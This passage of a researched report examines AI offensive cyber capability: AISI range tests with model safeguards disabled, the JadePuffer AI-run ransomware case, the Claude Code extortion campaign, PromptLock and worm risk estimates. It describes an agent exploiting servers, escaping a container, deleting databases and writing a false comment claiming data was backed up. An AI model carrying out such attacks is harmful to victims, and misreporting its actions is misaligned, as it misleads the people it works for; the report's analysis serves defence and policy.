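Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Two models now pass the test every time, so the institute cannot use it to measure how much further they could go. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), arguing that the progress of the strongest models changes the risk for every organisation.

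### What made the range easier or harder

AISI intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but a mistake in the router's settings let them disguise their connections as internal ones and go straight to the protected services. The result therefore overstates the models' ability to break in from outside. The error matters less when assessing attacks that start from a foothold inside the network, which criminals often get by tricking an employee or buying a stolen password.

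AISI also had to turn off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they did not work well on simulated machines. Intruders often use stolen logins to move through a network, so the missing protections probably made the test easier for the models, though nobody knows how much.

The range's software had no patches from September 2026 or later, so its newest patches were at least ten weeks old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. That made the attack easier than it would have been on a fully updated network. Such a delay is not unusual, however, as Verizon reports a median of 43 days to patch even flaws known to be exploited.

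AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with attacks, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with them. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient attacker may try to exploit the remaining 8.5%, but a long break-in requires the model to keep helping for hours, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Someone who stole the model could remove the safeguards, which would match AISI's test conditions in this respect.

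Other conditions made the range harder to break into than a real company's network. It had no employees to deceive, and it lacked the forgotten servers and old accounts that build up in most networks. But it was also small, so the agent had less to search and understand. AISI also noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

The range had no cloud services, which most organisations now use to manage accounts and security. This could bias the result either way. A large cloud provider may protect accounts better than a company would on its own, but one badly configured cloud account can expose a lot at once.

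The goal was also narrower than extortion. An attacker who controlled the research machines would be in a strong position, but to get a ransom they would still have to lock enough systems to stop the business, deal with its backups and negotiate. The result is therefore much stronger evidence for the scenario's first condition, getting into the network, than for the later ones.

### Nobody was watching

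The biggest omission was that no person or AI responded to warnings from the security software, which ran automatically on the machines. A company's security team might have noticed the experiments and disconnected the machine or cancelled the stolen login. The April test had been easier still, because The Last Ones had no defensive tools and AISI did not penalise actions that would have set off alerts.

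*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers against AI defenders on several sets of simulated networks, which gives an idea of how much a live defender might matter. The attackers' success ranged from 41% to 100% without defenders and from 0% to 55% with them. On one set of small networks, the best defensive strategies protected every target for as little as $1.31 per session.

The defenders did less well in a simulated business. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of machines lost by 45%. In a military scenario, the same model kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. Attackers used login details every time they successfully moved to another machine, so defenders gain a lot by watching who logs in where.

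These attackers were much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra. Opus 4.6 completed only half the steps of The Last Ones on average, and the same reduction may not hold for a model that invents its own methods. Some evidence suggests that the newer models are still easy to notice, though. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, found that the model scored 100% on short simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored only 52% on avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

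High scores on short tests can also mislead, since the older model scored 94% but failed Zero Energy every time. Irregular had noted in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that its performance worsened on tasks that required sustained reasoning. GPT-6 Astra apparently overcame much of that weakness, because its median success on Zero Energy took almost two days.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict AISI's result, but the two organisations were probably measuring different things. In Irregular's main test, a model must find new flaws in current, widely used products. AISI's agents faced a whole network with older patches, where they could combine several smaller weaknesses.

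The difference affects how to read OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety rules. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results support the rating. Zero Energy is good evidence for the second criterion, but Irregular's findings give less support to the first.

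Someone also has to be watching the network during the attack. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would finish before 10 a.m. on Saturday. A large bank has people monitoring its network all weekend, but a clinic whose IT contractor visits once a month may not notice anything until Monday.

### What $168 replaces

AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours, which would cost $2,000 at an illustrative $100 an hour. A person would presumably need longer for Zero Energy, so GPT-6.2 Astra was at least twelve times cheaper. The price has also fallen quickly. Even the low end of Hutchins's estimate for a Mythos Preview success on the easier range was about $8,000. The two calculations used different methods, but the gap is probably too large for that to fully explain it.

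A thousand attempts at $168 each would cost $168,000, which a successful criminal group could afford. Rob T. Lee saw the computing bill as an obstacle, but for such a group it would be a minor one. A provider could still cut the attackers off.

Major operations by states are far larger. A cautious lower estimate, based on rough evidence, is 10,000 hours of skilled human labour for an attack on a government department or critical infrastructure. In the SolarWinds operation, which came to light in December 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russia hid malicious code in updates to software that thousands of organisations used. Technology executives told the US Senate that at least 1,000 engineers had been involved, but their companies had been victims, which gave them reason to exaggerate. If 200 people had worked full time for two months, the total would be 64,000 hours. The estimate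 of 10,000 is lower to allow for smaller operations.

AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, a companion to a scenario of rapid AI progress, describes one class of operation as the work of about ten experienced professionals over several months, with a budget of up to $1 million. Ten people working 40 hours a week would reach 10,000 hours in 25 weeks, and at $100 an hour they would cost $1 million. The next class up, typical of state-sponsored groups, involves about 100 people for a year, or very roughly 180,000 hours, so the 10,000-hour figure is low for a state.

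The $1 million and $168 figures cover different work, so their ratio of about 6,000 doesn't measure how much cheaper AI has made such operations. AISI chose the target, connected the agent to it and provided the tools. A state's hackers have to study their target, write malware that its defences won't recognise, and set up servers around the world to disguise where their instructions come from. The SolarWinds hackers also had to stay hidden for months, and AI cannot shorten the wait for victims to install an update.

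An agent that fails on a test range gets a fresh copy of the network for its next attempt, but after a failed attack on a real ministry, the defenders may repair the flaw, change the passwords and warn other governments.

Suppose that breaking through the network takes up a fifth of a 10,000-hour operation. Even if AI did all of that work, people would still have to do the other 8,000 hours. For one person to do the work of ten, AI would have to do 90% of the whole job, including preparation and avoiding detection. AISI's tests do not measure most of that work.

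An ordinary extortionist can skip much of it. Someone extorting a clinic only needs to stay hidden until the records are locked, and the clinic's network is probably much easier to break into than Zero Energy.

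## An AI-run ransomware attack: JadePuffer, July 2026

On 1 July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig announced that it had recorded an AI agent carrying out a ransomware attack on a real victim, from the break-in to the ransom note. Its researchers named the attacker JadePuffer. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, described the attack as the first documented case of its kind.

The victim was far easier to break into than AISI's hardest range, and the agent used no new methods. It still destroyed a database in daily use within about half an hour. It was much worse at extortion, because the victim could not have recovered the data by paying.

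### From an old flaw to a ransom note

The agent got in through Langflow, a free tool for building AI applications. Some versions have a flaw that lets anyone who can reach the server run programs on it without a password. A patch already existed, and the US government had put the flaw on its list of exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025, more than a year before Sysdig's report.

Once inside, it searched the server for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, and keys to cloud services and AI models. It copied the logins in Langflow's database and explored the neighbouring network, where it found a storage server that still had its factory password. It also set the Langflow server to contact the attacker's machine every half hour, which gave it a way back in.

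The real target was a separate database server that anyone could reach from the internet, and the agent already had its main administrator's password. The server also ran Nacos, a system that stores the settings other programs need to find each other and work together. The agent tried to take over Nacos in several ways at once, including a flaw known since 2021 and a default security key that many owners never change. Clark lists the unchanged key among the victim's weaknesses, but also reports that the server rejected it and that the agent then dropped that approach. The agent could also get in by using its control of the database to add its own administrator account.

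The most quoted detail of the case is how the agent responded when its first login with that account failed. The agent tested two possible causes, then deleted the account and sent 15 lines of new code that recreated it in a different way. The new code arrived 31 seconds after the failed login, and the next login worked 11 seconds later.

The agent then encrypted all 1,342 settings in Nacos and deleted the originals and their history. It left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and an email address, and two minutes later it replaced the note with one that gave the exact number of items. The note did not name a sum in the version Sysdig published.

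Finally the agent deleted whole databases, choosing ones its code labelled "High-ROI" (high return on investment). When one deletion failed because other data depended on that database, the agent worked out the cause and got round it. An extortionist needs the victim's data to be recoverable, so deleting the databases was a strange choice.

### How Sysdig knew it was an AI

Sysdig could watch the attack because the Langflow server was evidently a decoy. Sysdig's researchers had planted text there that gave a file's location in ordinary sentences, and the attacker read the text and went to that location. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), Clark explained that a normal hacking program cannot extract a location from such text because it has no fixed pattern to search for.

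A patient person could have done the same, so the planted text is most convincing when combined with the speed. The attacker sent more than 600 pieces of code, each with a purpose, in a short time. A prepared program can also react in 31 seconds, but only to failures its author foresaw, and this attacker corrected many different failures. Its code was full of plain-English notes explaining each step, which people rarely write in code they will use once. Together, these are good evidence that an AI carried out the technical work, although Sysdig could not see which model it was or what instructions it had.

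Sysdig had a less complete view of the victim's server. It knows what happened there from the commands the agent sent through the decoy. Sysdig has not named the victim.

The agent's many attempts also made it easy to notice. Clark said language models will try every route, including wrong ones, and that asking a model to be stealthy makes it more likely to refuse the job. GPT-6 Astra had a similar weakness in Irregular's tests.

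Accounts differ on how much time this gives defenders. Roey Eliyahu, who runs Salt Security, argued in ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* that the time between the first warning and serious damage is "now measured in seconds, not hours." Sysdig's Crystal Morin was more hopeful on the podcast. The attack on the database took about 30 minutes, which she considered long enough to stop it before everything was gone. Her figure is the better guide here because it comes from the attack itself, but half an hour is enough only if someone is on duty or an automatic system can cut the connection.

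### What a person did

Early coverage made the attack sound more independent than it was. The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) used the phrase "no human at the keyboard". The following week, Clark clarified that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the attack, according to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*. Someone had also obtained the database password in an earlier break-in and given it to the agent. In its original analysis, Sysdig had said only that the password's origin was unknown.

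The password matters most because it let the agent log in to the database server as its administrator, without having to get past the server's defences. The attack is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that an AI can get from the internet to a victim's most important data by itself. AISI's tests are better evidence of that, because the Astra models started on Zero Energy without an account.

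"I think there's always a human behind it," Clark said on the podcast in August. By then Sysdig was tracking more than 100 attackers who relied on AI agents in this way. Most only broke in and stole passwords, but JadePuffer stood out because it went on to extortion.

Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) reported that Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company, worried that the coverage was losing sight of this human operator. Walton thought the operator looked unskilled. If so, this criminal is less worrying, but other people with little skill may be able to do similar damage, since this one managed to destroy a working database.

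The agent may also have cost its operator very little. Clark noted that criminals can run agents on stolen AI accounts, and the keys this agent looked for included those for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google. The operator could use one victim's account to attack the next, leaving victims with the computing bill that Rob T. Lee saw as an obstacle.

### A ransom that could buy nothing

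Ransomware normally encrypts data with a key that the criminals keep. JadePuffer's agent generated a random key, displayed it once in the program's output, and didn't save it or send it anywhere. Sysdig concluded that the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying. A copy of the key might conceivably survive in the agent's record of the session, but nothing suggests that the operator kept a copy or knew to look for one.

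A key would not have restored the deleted databases anyway. The agent wrote in a code comment that it had already copied the data to another server, but Sysdig found no sign of a copy. An AI that writes false notes may mislead its operator as well as the victim, and this operator could have negotiated believing that the data was safe.

The payment address was doubtful too. It is the standard example of one type of Bitcoin address and appears throughout the documentation that models learn from. It also belongs to a live wallet, which has received about 46 bitcoins in 737 transactions and is now empty. Sysdig could not tell whether the operator controlled that wallet or the agent had reproduced the address from its training data, in which case a ransom would have gone to a stranger.

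In the scenario's terms, this was closer to sabotage with a ransom note. Future victims who hear of such cases have less reason to pay.

### The operator comes back with a key

The missing key was an easy mistake to fix. On 20 July Sysdig reported that JadePuffer had returned to the same Langflow server with a purpose-built ransomware program called ENCFORGE. In *JADEPUFFER evolves*, Clark (2026) connected the two attacks through the email address in the ransom notes.

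ENCFORGE handles keys the way established ransomware does. It encrypts the files with a fresh key, then encrypts that key with a public key built into the program. Only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it, so the program can safely leave the encrypted key on the victim's machine, and the operator can decrypt it after payment. The operator may have learned of the earlier mistake from Sysdig's analysis, which had publicly pointed it out less than three weeks before.

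The agent had trouble delivering the new program, ENCFORGE. After a download failed, it wrote six scripts in under six minutes, each correcting a fault in the one before, until it could get out of the sealed-off environment in which Langflow ran and into the machine underneath. It made sense for an extortionist to leave the encryption to a finished program, because encryption has to work every time if the criminal wants to be paid. Sysdig could not tell whether a person or an AI had written ENCFORGE, though Clark thought the operator had probably used AI.

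The program looks for about 180 file types, including many that store AI models and the data used to train them. Sysdig estimated that rebuilding one AI model customised for a business would cost $75,000 to $500,000, so a company without a backup might consider paying a ransom of that size. The server in this attack had no such models to lock.

ENCFORGE also cannot steal data, so JadePuffer could not threaten to publish any, and a victim with a good backup could ignore the demand. In the first attack, the agent's handling of the key had made restoration impossible, but in the second, restoration depended on whether the operator would keep a promise, as in ordinary ransomware. An AI-run attack can therefore meet the scenario's fourth condition where the damage is limited to locked files. The condition is harder to meet in an attack on power stations or water pumps, because the attack can break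 the equipment itself.

### Who does what in other attacks

JadePuffer is one of several extortion cases since 2025 in which an AI did part of the work. The cases differ in how much people still had to do.

| Case | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion with Claude, 2025 | Helped break into networks, sorted stolen data, worked out demands, wrote ransom notes | Directed the operation and gave the AI standing instructions |
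| Ransomware 3.0, 2025 | Searched test machines, chose files, wrote the attack code and the note | Built the prototype and placed it on the machines |
| JadePuffer, first attack, 2026 | Carried out the technical work from break-in to ransom note | Chose the victim, set up servers, supplied a stolen password |
| 3AM attack on schools, 2026 | Probably corrected and retried failed commands | Probably chose each new task |

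The Claude case became public in August 2025. A hacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and demand money in return for not publishing it. The victims included government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions, and the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency (The Japan Times, 2025).

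This hacker used AI better than JadePuffer did for the business side of extortion. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), Claude analysed the victims' stolen financial records and suggested how much ransom to demand. This is skilled work in a criminal gang, but the hacker could repeat it for each victim with little effort. The hacker did not encrypt the victims' systems, so nothing had to be restored and no decryption key could be lost.

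The case covers some of the sectors in the scenario, but stealing a hospital's records does not by itself stop treatment. The sums were also small compared with a ransom demanded from a whole society. If all 17 victims had received the highest demand, the total would have been $8.5 million. Anthropic could detect the operation and ban the accounts because everything ran through its own service, but it could not do this to a criminal running a freely available model on a private machine.

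Researchers at New York University showed how that might work. Their prototype, Ransomware 3.0, is the program that ESET found and announced as PromptLock. It contains instructions in plain English instead of finished attack code. On each machine, it sends these instructions to a language model, which writes new code to explore the system, pick out valuable files, steal or encrypt them, and compose a ransom note that mentions what it found. The code changes with each run, so it is harder to detect with security software that searches for known malicious code.

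The researchers tested it with two of OpenAI's freely available models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on set-ups representing a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. The models correctly flagged between 63% and 96% of the sensitive files, depending on the type of machine. A complete run used about 23,000 tokens and would cost roughly $0.70 with a leading commercial model, according to Tom's Hardware. A criminal using a freely available model would pay only for the computer.

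The researchers had already put the program on the machine, so the 70 cents did not include the cost of breaking in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens, more than 3,000 times as many as the 70-cent run, and most of them went into getting through the network. An extortionist who already had access to hundreds of machines would pay only for reading files and writing a personal threatening note, or about 70 cents per victim.

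In July 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a campaign in which an agent picked its own targets. In JadePuffer's case, a person did this. The difference matters for the scenario's second condition, because a person who has to choose each victim by hand cannot attack thousands of networks at once.

The 3AM case, made public on 3 November, shows a more modest use of AI. One of the affiliates who carry out attacks for the 3AM ransomware gang broke into a group of UK schools and linked their separate account systems, so that a login from one would work in the next. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, a report for the security company Bitdefender, Baciu called the attack a hybrid of human and AI work. The attacker relied almost entirely on tools that come with Windows.

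The evidence that the attacker used AI comes mostly from timing. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, regardless of how much had changed. In one sequence the attacker repeated a command after 41 seconds, changed a small part of it 49 seconds later, and sent a complete rewrite for a different tool 47 seconds after that. A person would normally need longer for the rewrite than for the small change. But new tasks began after pauses of several minutes. Baciu inferred that a person was deciding what to do next while a model handled the retries.

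That is a reasonable reading, and the attacker also made mistakes typical of a language model, such as using a login method that did not match the manual for the schools' backup software. But the evidence for an AI attacker is weaker than with JadePuffer, because Bitdefender had no planted text and never saw the attacker's machine. A person might have been copying commands between a chatbot and the victim's network, and nine retries are a small sample.

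Experienced criminals may well prefer this arrangement to JadePuffer's. They still make the decisions that affect whether they get paid, and use AI for the tedious work of reading error messages. The arrangement also fits Marcus Hutchins's argument that ransomware gangs do well enough without handing their business over to AI. If Bitdefender is right, the schools' attacker used AI to speed up a familiar method of spreading through connected networks.

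### Is AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks?

In October 2026, a CBS News headline made a much larger claim: *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. If that meant attacks like JadePuffer had become normal, the scenario would already be well under way. The figure comes from a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries by Semperis, which sells protection for the systems that manage logins and accounts.

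"Linked" means very little here. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* states that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". In the same report, 40% of respondents said they had suffered an "AI-based" attack, a term the summary does not define, and 44% said attackers had exploited their own AI agents or systems. These two figures add up to 84%. Semperis does not say it reached the total this way, but if it did, more than half of the 84% comes from attackers exploiting the victim's own AI. A company whose customer service chatbot leaked a password might count, even if a person carried out the rest of the attack.

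The number may also describe victims rather than attacks, since the article below the headline referred to attacks experienced by 84% of surveyed victims. The difference is large when the same organisations are hit repeatedly. If every victim suffered three attacks, and each attack had an independent 46% chance of involving AI, about 84% of victims would face AI at least once, even though more than half of the attacks would not involve it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*, reports that 69% of the organisations in the survey had suffered several successful attacks within a year.

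All 1,200 respondents worked at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, so the survey leaves out failed attempts. If AI helps criminals succeed, the survey would overstate AI's share of all attempts. It also relies on victims knowing what the attacker used. Sysdig needed planted text and a full record of the commands to be confident about JadePuffer, and Bitdefender's investigators could only infer that an AI was involved from the length of pauses. Most victims have much less evidence, and after a year of news about AI hackers they may suspect AI in any attack that was fast or well written.

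In a survey by Proofpoint, a company that sells email security, 65% of the organisations hit by ransomware said that AI had made the attack more effective, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*. They mostly meant more convincing phishing emails (messages that trick staff into giving up a password), impersonation and the theft of logins. AI plausibly helps most ransomware gangs in these ways. Better phishing gets more criminals into more networks, but a person can still run the attack from there.

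## Spreading everywhere at once: WannaCry, NotPetya and the internet

The nearest precedents for an attack on much of society at once are WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017 that spread without anyone choosing each victim. WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours in May and caused roughly $1 billion of damage. NotPetya infected perhaps 670,000 in June and caused roughly $10 billion. Both displayed a ransom demand, and neither used AI.

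These estimates come from *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In 2025, Halstead cited the history of cyberattack damage as a reason for calm. The new study examines how AI might change that pattern.

### WannaCry's seven hours

By 2012 the NSA had an exploit called EternalBlue for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. It gave an attacker the highest level of control over a machine without the victim having to open or click anything. The NSA used it secretly for at least five years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it along with other NSA tools.

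The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later, and on 12 May North Korean hackers released WannaCry. The patch had been available for 59 days by then, but many owners had not installed it.

Each infected computer looked for vulnerable machines on its own network and at random internet addresses, then copied the worm to any it found. The number of infections doubled about every 1.2 hours. The worm encrypted the files on each machine and demanded payment in bitcoin.

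Before encrypting anything, WannaCry tried to contact a gibberish web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins noticed that nobody owned the address and registered it for a small fee to track the worm. He only learned afterwards that this had switched off most of the attack. Nobody outside North Korea knows why the kill switch was there, but Hutchins suspects that the worm escaped before its developers had finished it.

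WannaCry failed as extortion. Its bitcoin addresses received about $250,000, or roughly a dollar per infected computer. The attackers had no way to match a payment to a machine, so paying did not reliably get a victim's files back, and very few people paid. Hackers working for North Korea have since made far more by choosing their targets. In 2025 they stole up to $1.5 billion from one cryptocurrency exchange, about 6,000 times what WannaCry brought in.

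### NotPetya's false ransom note

On 27 June 2017 Russian state hackers attacked Ukraine through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that about 80% of Ukrainian firms used. They took over its update system, so their worm, NotPetya, arrived disguised as an ordinary update. Inside a company's network, NotPetya used EternalBlue and a second stolen NSA exploit against machines without the March patch. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to other machines, including fully patched ones. One unpatched computer could therefore expose an otherwise well-patched company.

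NotPetya left Ukraine through the internal networks of international companies, rather than jumping from one organisation to another over the internet as WannaCry did. The shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Ukraine, and the worm spread from there to Maersk's systems worldwide. NotPetya also hit many companies in Russia, which the attackers presumably did not want.

The NotPetya attackers demanded bitcoin in a note on victims' screens, which also displayed a long identification code. In working ransomware, the criminals use such a code to find or calculate the victim's decryption key. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky found that NotPetya's code was a random string unconnected to the key, so even its makers could not have used it to recover files. The worm also scrambled the index used to locate files on the disk. The email provider closed the attackers' only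 contact address on the day of the attack. The attackers probably included the note to make an attack by a state look like crime.

Victims had to rebuild their systems themselves. Maersk's chairman later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. JadePuffer's first victim also had to rebuild in 2026, although in that case the agent had apparently lost the key by mistake. NotPetya met the scenario's condition of reaching many networks at once, and it stopped companies from working, but its makers could not have restored the systems they broke.

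### How much the worms cost, and might have cost

The $10 billion figure for NotPetya rests mainly on one academic study. It counted $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies that the worm hit directly, and another $7.3 billion at their customers. Some of the lost revenue probably went to competitors, which inflates the total, but the study also understates the damage by leaving out governments and all Ukrainian companies. A cruder method, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost national income, gives only $2.6 billion.

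The evidence on WannaCry is weaker. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at $1 billion to $4 billion. They reached the lower figure by scaling up the costs to hospitals in England, and have little confidence in it.

Both worms could have done much more harm. The study estimates that the worst versions of the 2017 worms would have caused around $100 billion in damage, though it cautions that better security may have lowered the figure since. Assuming constant growth gives a much higher figure. Without the kill switch, and with no patch available, WannaCry would have reached about 78 million machines in ten more hours if it had kept doubling at the same rate, causing $674 billion in damage at the same cost per machine. The study's estimate is lower because growth slows as a worm runs out of new machines to infect and owners disconnect their computers. Damage also levels off, since a company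 that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the rest costs it less.

In 2019, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, estimated a similar range of total losses, $85 billion to $193 billion, for a scenario in which ransomware spreads by email to between 250,000 and 613,000 companies. Ransom payments made up only $1 billion to $2 billion of that, because Lloyd's assumed victims would pay to recover just 4% of the locked devices, at $700 each. Nearly all the rest was lost business. An attacker with a working payment system could therefore do about $100 of damage for every dollar earned.

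### The shortage of elite exploits

Individual hackers released worms regularly between 1998 and 2005, and some infected millions of machines. They mostly spread as email attachments, which spam filters now catch. The best available list includes only two major worm attacks since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, and both came within eleven weeks of the Shadow Brokers' leak. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main obstacle is getting hold of an "elite exploit", which they define as one that needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run programs remotely, gives at least administrator control, and works on more than 10 million systems.

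NSA analysts reportedly took nearly a year to develop EternalBlue. Brokers who resell exploits to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for one of this quality, a price that would collapse if tens of thousands of freelance hackers could produce them. The work has also become harder. EternalBlue was enough on its own, but an attacker today would probably need to combine three or four exploits for the same effect.

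The leak is also evidence that an elite exploit is not enough to build a destructive worm. Anyone could download EternalBlue from 14 April 2017, and many hobbyists would have liked to cause chaos with it. Yet states made both of the destructive worms, and North Korea's was full of errors. One unknown developer did build a worm called EternalRocks from seven of the leaked tools, but it did no damage, and the developer shut it down after the press noticed it. Most people who wanted to do harm apparently could not build the rest of a worm before enough machines had the patch. This obstacle would remain if AI only found exploits, but a model that can write an exploit can probably also write a worm, since both depend on general programming skill.

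### GovAI's risk model

For each type of attacker, the study's model combines capability and willingness with the damage a worm would do. Capability is the chance that such an attacker could both develop an elite exploit and build a worm around it within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one attacker of that type would release the worm if able to.

Multiplying capability *c* by willingness *w* gives the yearly chance of an attack by one type of attacker. The chance that at least one of the five types attacks is 1 minus the chance that none does:

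P = 1 − (1 − *c*₁*w*₁)(1 − *c*₂*w*₂) … (1 − *c*₅*w*₅)

The expected damage is P times the damage from one worm. The study's middle estimates, given below, assume no further progress in AI.

| Attacker | Could develop an elite exploit | Could build the rest of the worm | At least one would be willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | about 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Professional hacker working alone | 0.1% | 8% | 85% |
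| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 6% | 33% | 4% |
| State team of 100 | 33% | 100% | 4% |
| State team of 1,000 | 95% | 100% | 3% |

The people most willing to release a worm are the least able to make one. With these numbers, the chance of a major worm in a given year is about 4%, and nearly all of that chance comes from states. If such a worm did $10 billion of damage, the expected damage would be about $0.4 billion a year.

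The study then supposes that AI enables a quarter of professional hackers working alone to develop an elite exploit in three months. Replacing 0.1% with 25% in the table, and changing nothing else, raises the yearly chance of a worm only to about 6%, because few of these hackers could build the rest of the worm. If AI did that too, the chance would be about 25% and the expected damage $2.5 billion. This calculation is simplified, but it shows how much the risk depends on the supposedly easier part of the work. The study itself estimates that the expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

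The model probably understates the risk because it assumes that all attackers of one type succeed or fail together. There may be 10,000 to 100,000 professional hackers working alone, so if a quarter of them could develop an elite exploit, thousands of people would have one. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that they should perhaps have included the number of attackers separately.

### What the forecasters expected

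GovAI also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. Twenty-one people answered in July and August 2025, and 17, only four of them experts, answered in December and January. All answered before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos.

They considered a world in which AI had given hackers this new ability and anyone could download the model without safeguards. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was roughly three times higher than if AI had stood still. The median expected damage from all worms that year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. That is more than the risk model estimates, partly because the risk model counts only the first attack.

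The respondents also compared two ways a company could reduce the risk. It could keep the model on its own servers and train it to refuse dangerous requests, or it could give trusted defenders the unrestricted model four months before releasing it to everyone. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would lower the risk, but individuals disagreed widely about how much. Several said safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers. Some doubted four months was long enough, or saw little point in a delay if everyone eventually got the model.

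The PHP emergency suggests that the doubts were reasonable. PHP's maintainers needed 71 days for one repair, and the median time to install an important patch is 43 days. Together, these delays would take up almost the whole head start, and many systems would still be unpatched when it ended.

Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat all these figures as rough orders of magnitude. They chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the study. Most of the answers concern a hypothetical world, so nobody can check them. The model also leaves out any benefit AI brings to defenders and any worm that rewrites itself as it spreads. An AI agent that adapts to each new network would be such a worm, so the study omits the version of the threat closest to the full scenario.

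AI has also advanced faster than the respondents expected. The median superforecaster thought hackers would gain this ability in 2029, and the median expert said 2031. The study calls both dates conservative in light of Mythos, and OpenAI's Astra models have since done far better on the UK government's tests. But companies have kept their strongest models on their own servers. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, a task close to what an elite exploit requires.

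### What "taking down the internet" would mean

A worm damages computers on the internet but can leave the connections between them intact. Predictions of a catastrophic cyberattack often describe everything failing at once. In *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a commentary for the Washington research institute CSIS, Andrew Faulhaber imagines a day in 2030 when power, banks, phones and flights all stop. He does not explain how one attack would reach them all. It would probably have to go through something they share, and for online services there are three main candidates.

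Routing determines the path data takes across the internet, which consists of many thousands of separate networks. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. If a network withdraws these announcements, its machines keep running but nobody outside can connect to them. Networks largely accept what their neighbours announce, so a mistake by a big network can spread.

The domain name system works like a phone book. When someone types a name such as bbc.co.uk, the system returns the numerical address that computers use. If it fails, browsers may be unable to find a website even though the site itself is working.

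Cloud providers are the newest of the three. Many banks, shops and government offices rent space on servers owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Google instead of running their own. Others send their traffic through a company such as Cloudflare for protection. A failure at one provider can stop thousands of otherwise unrelated organisations.

Large failures have happened at several of these shared points, mostly by accident.

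| Outage | What failed | Who lost service | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyn, October 2016 | A domain name company, under a flood of hostile traffic | Users of Twitter, Netflix, Reddit and other sites, mainly in North America and Europe | About two hours, then one more after a second wave |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Windows machines that received a faulty security update | Airlines, hospitals, banks and others, with 8.5 million machines down | 78 minutes to withdraw the update, six days to get about 97% of machines back |
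| Amazon, October 2025 | The address record of a database service in Virginia | Banks, games, messaging apps and government sites in many countries | About three hours for the record, 15 for everything |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Traffic-screening software, after a file grew too large | Users of X, ChatGPT and many other sites | About three hours for most traffic, six for all of it |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Email and office tools, partly because a server upgrade failed | More than 450 million users | About 19 hours |

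The attack on Dyn is the only deliberate one in the table. The attackers used hijacked cameras and video recorders to target Sony's PlayStation network. One of them, who later pleaded guilty, was a minor at the time. The attack required little skill, yet it made some of the world's largest websites unreachable for a few hours, which the attackers had not particularly intended.

Most of these failures ended within a day because engineers could correct one record or setting and the correction then reached everybody. The CrowdStrike failure lasted longer, even though the faulty update reached fewer than 1% of the world's Windows machines and the company withdrew it in little over an hour. The affected machines could not start, so they could not receive a correction, and people had to repair many of them one at a time. An attack that damages computers, as the 2017 worms did, is therefore likely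 to cause a longer outage than one that disrupts connections.

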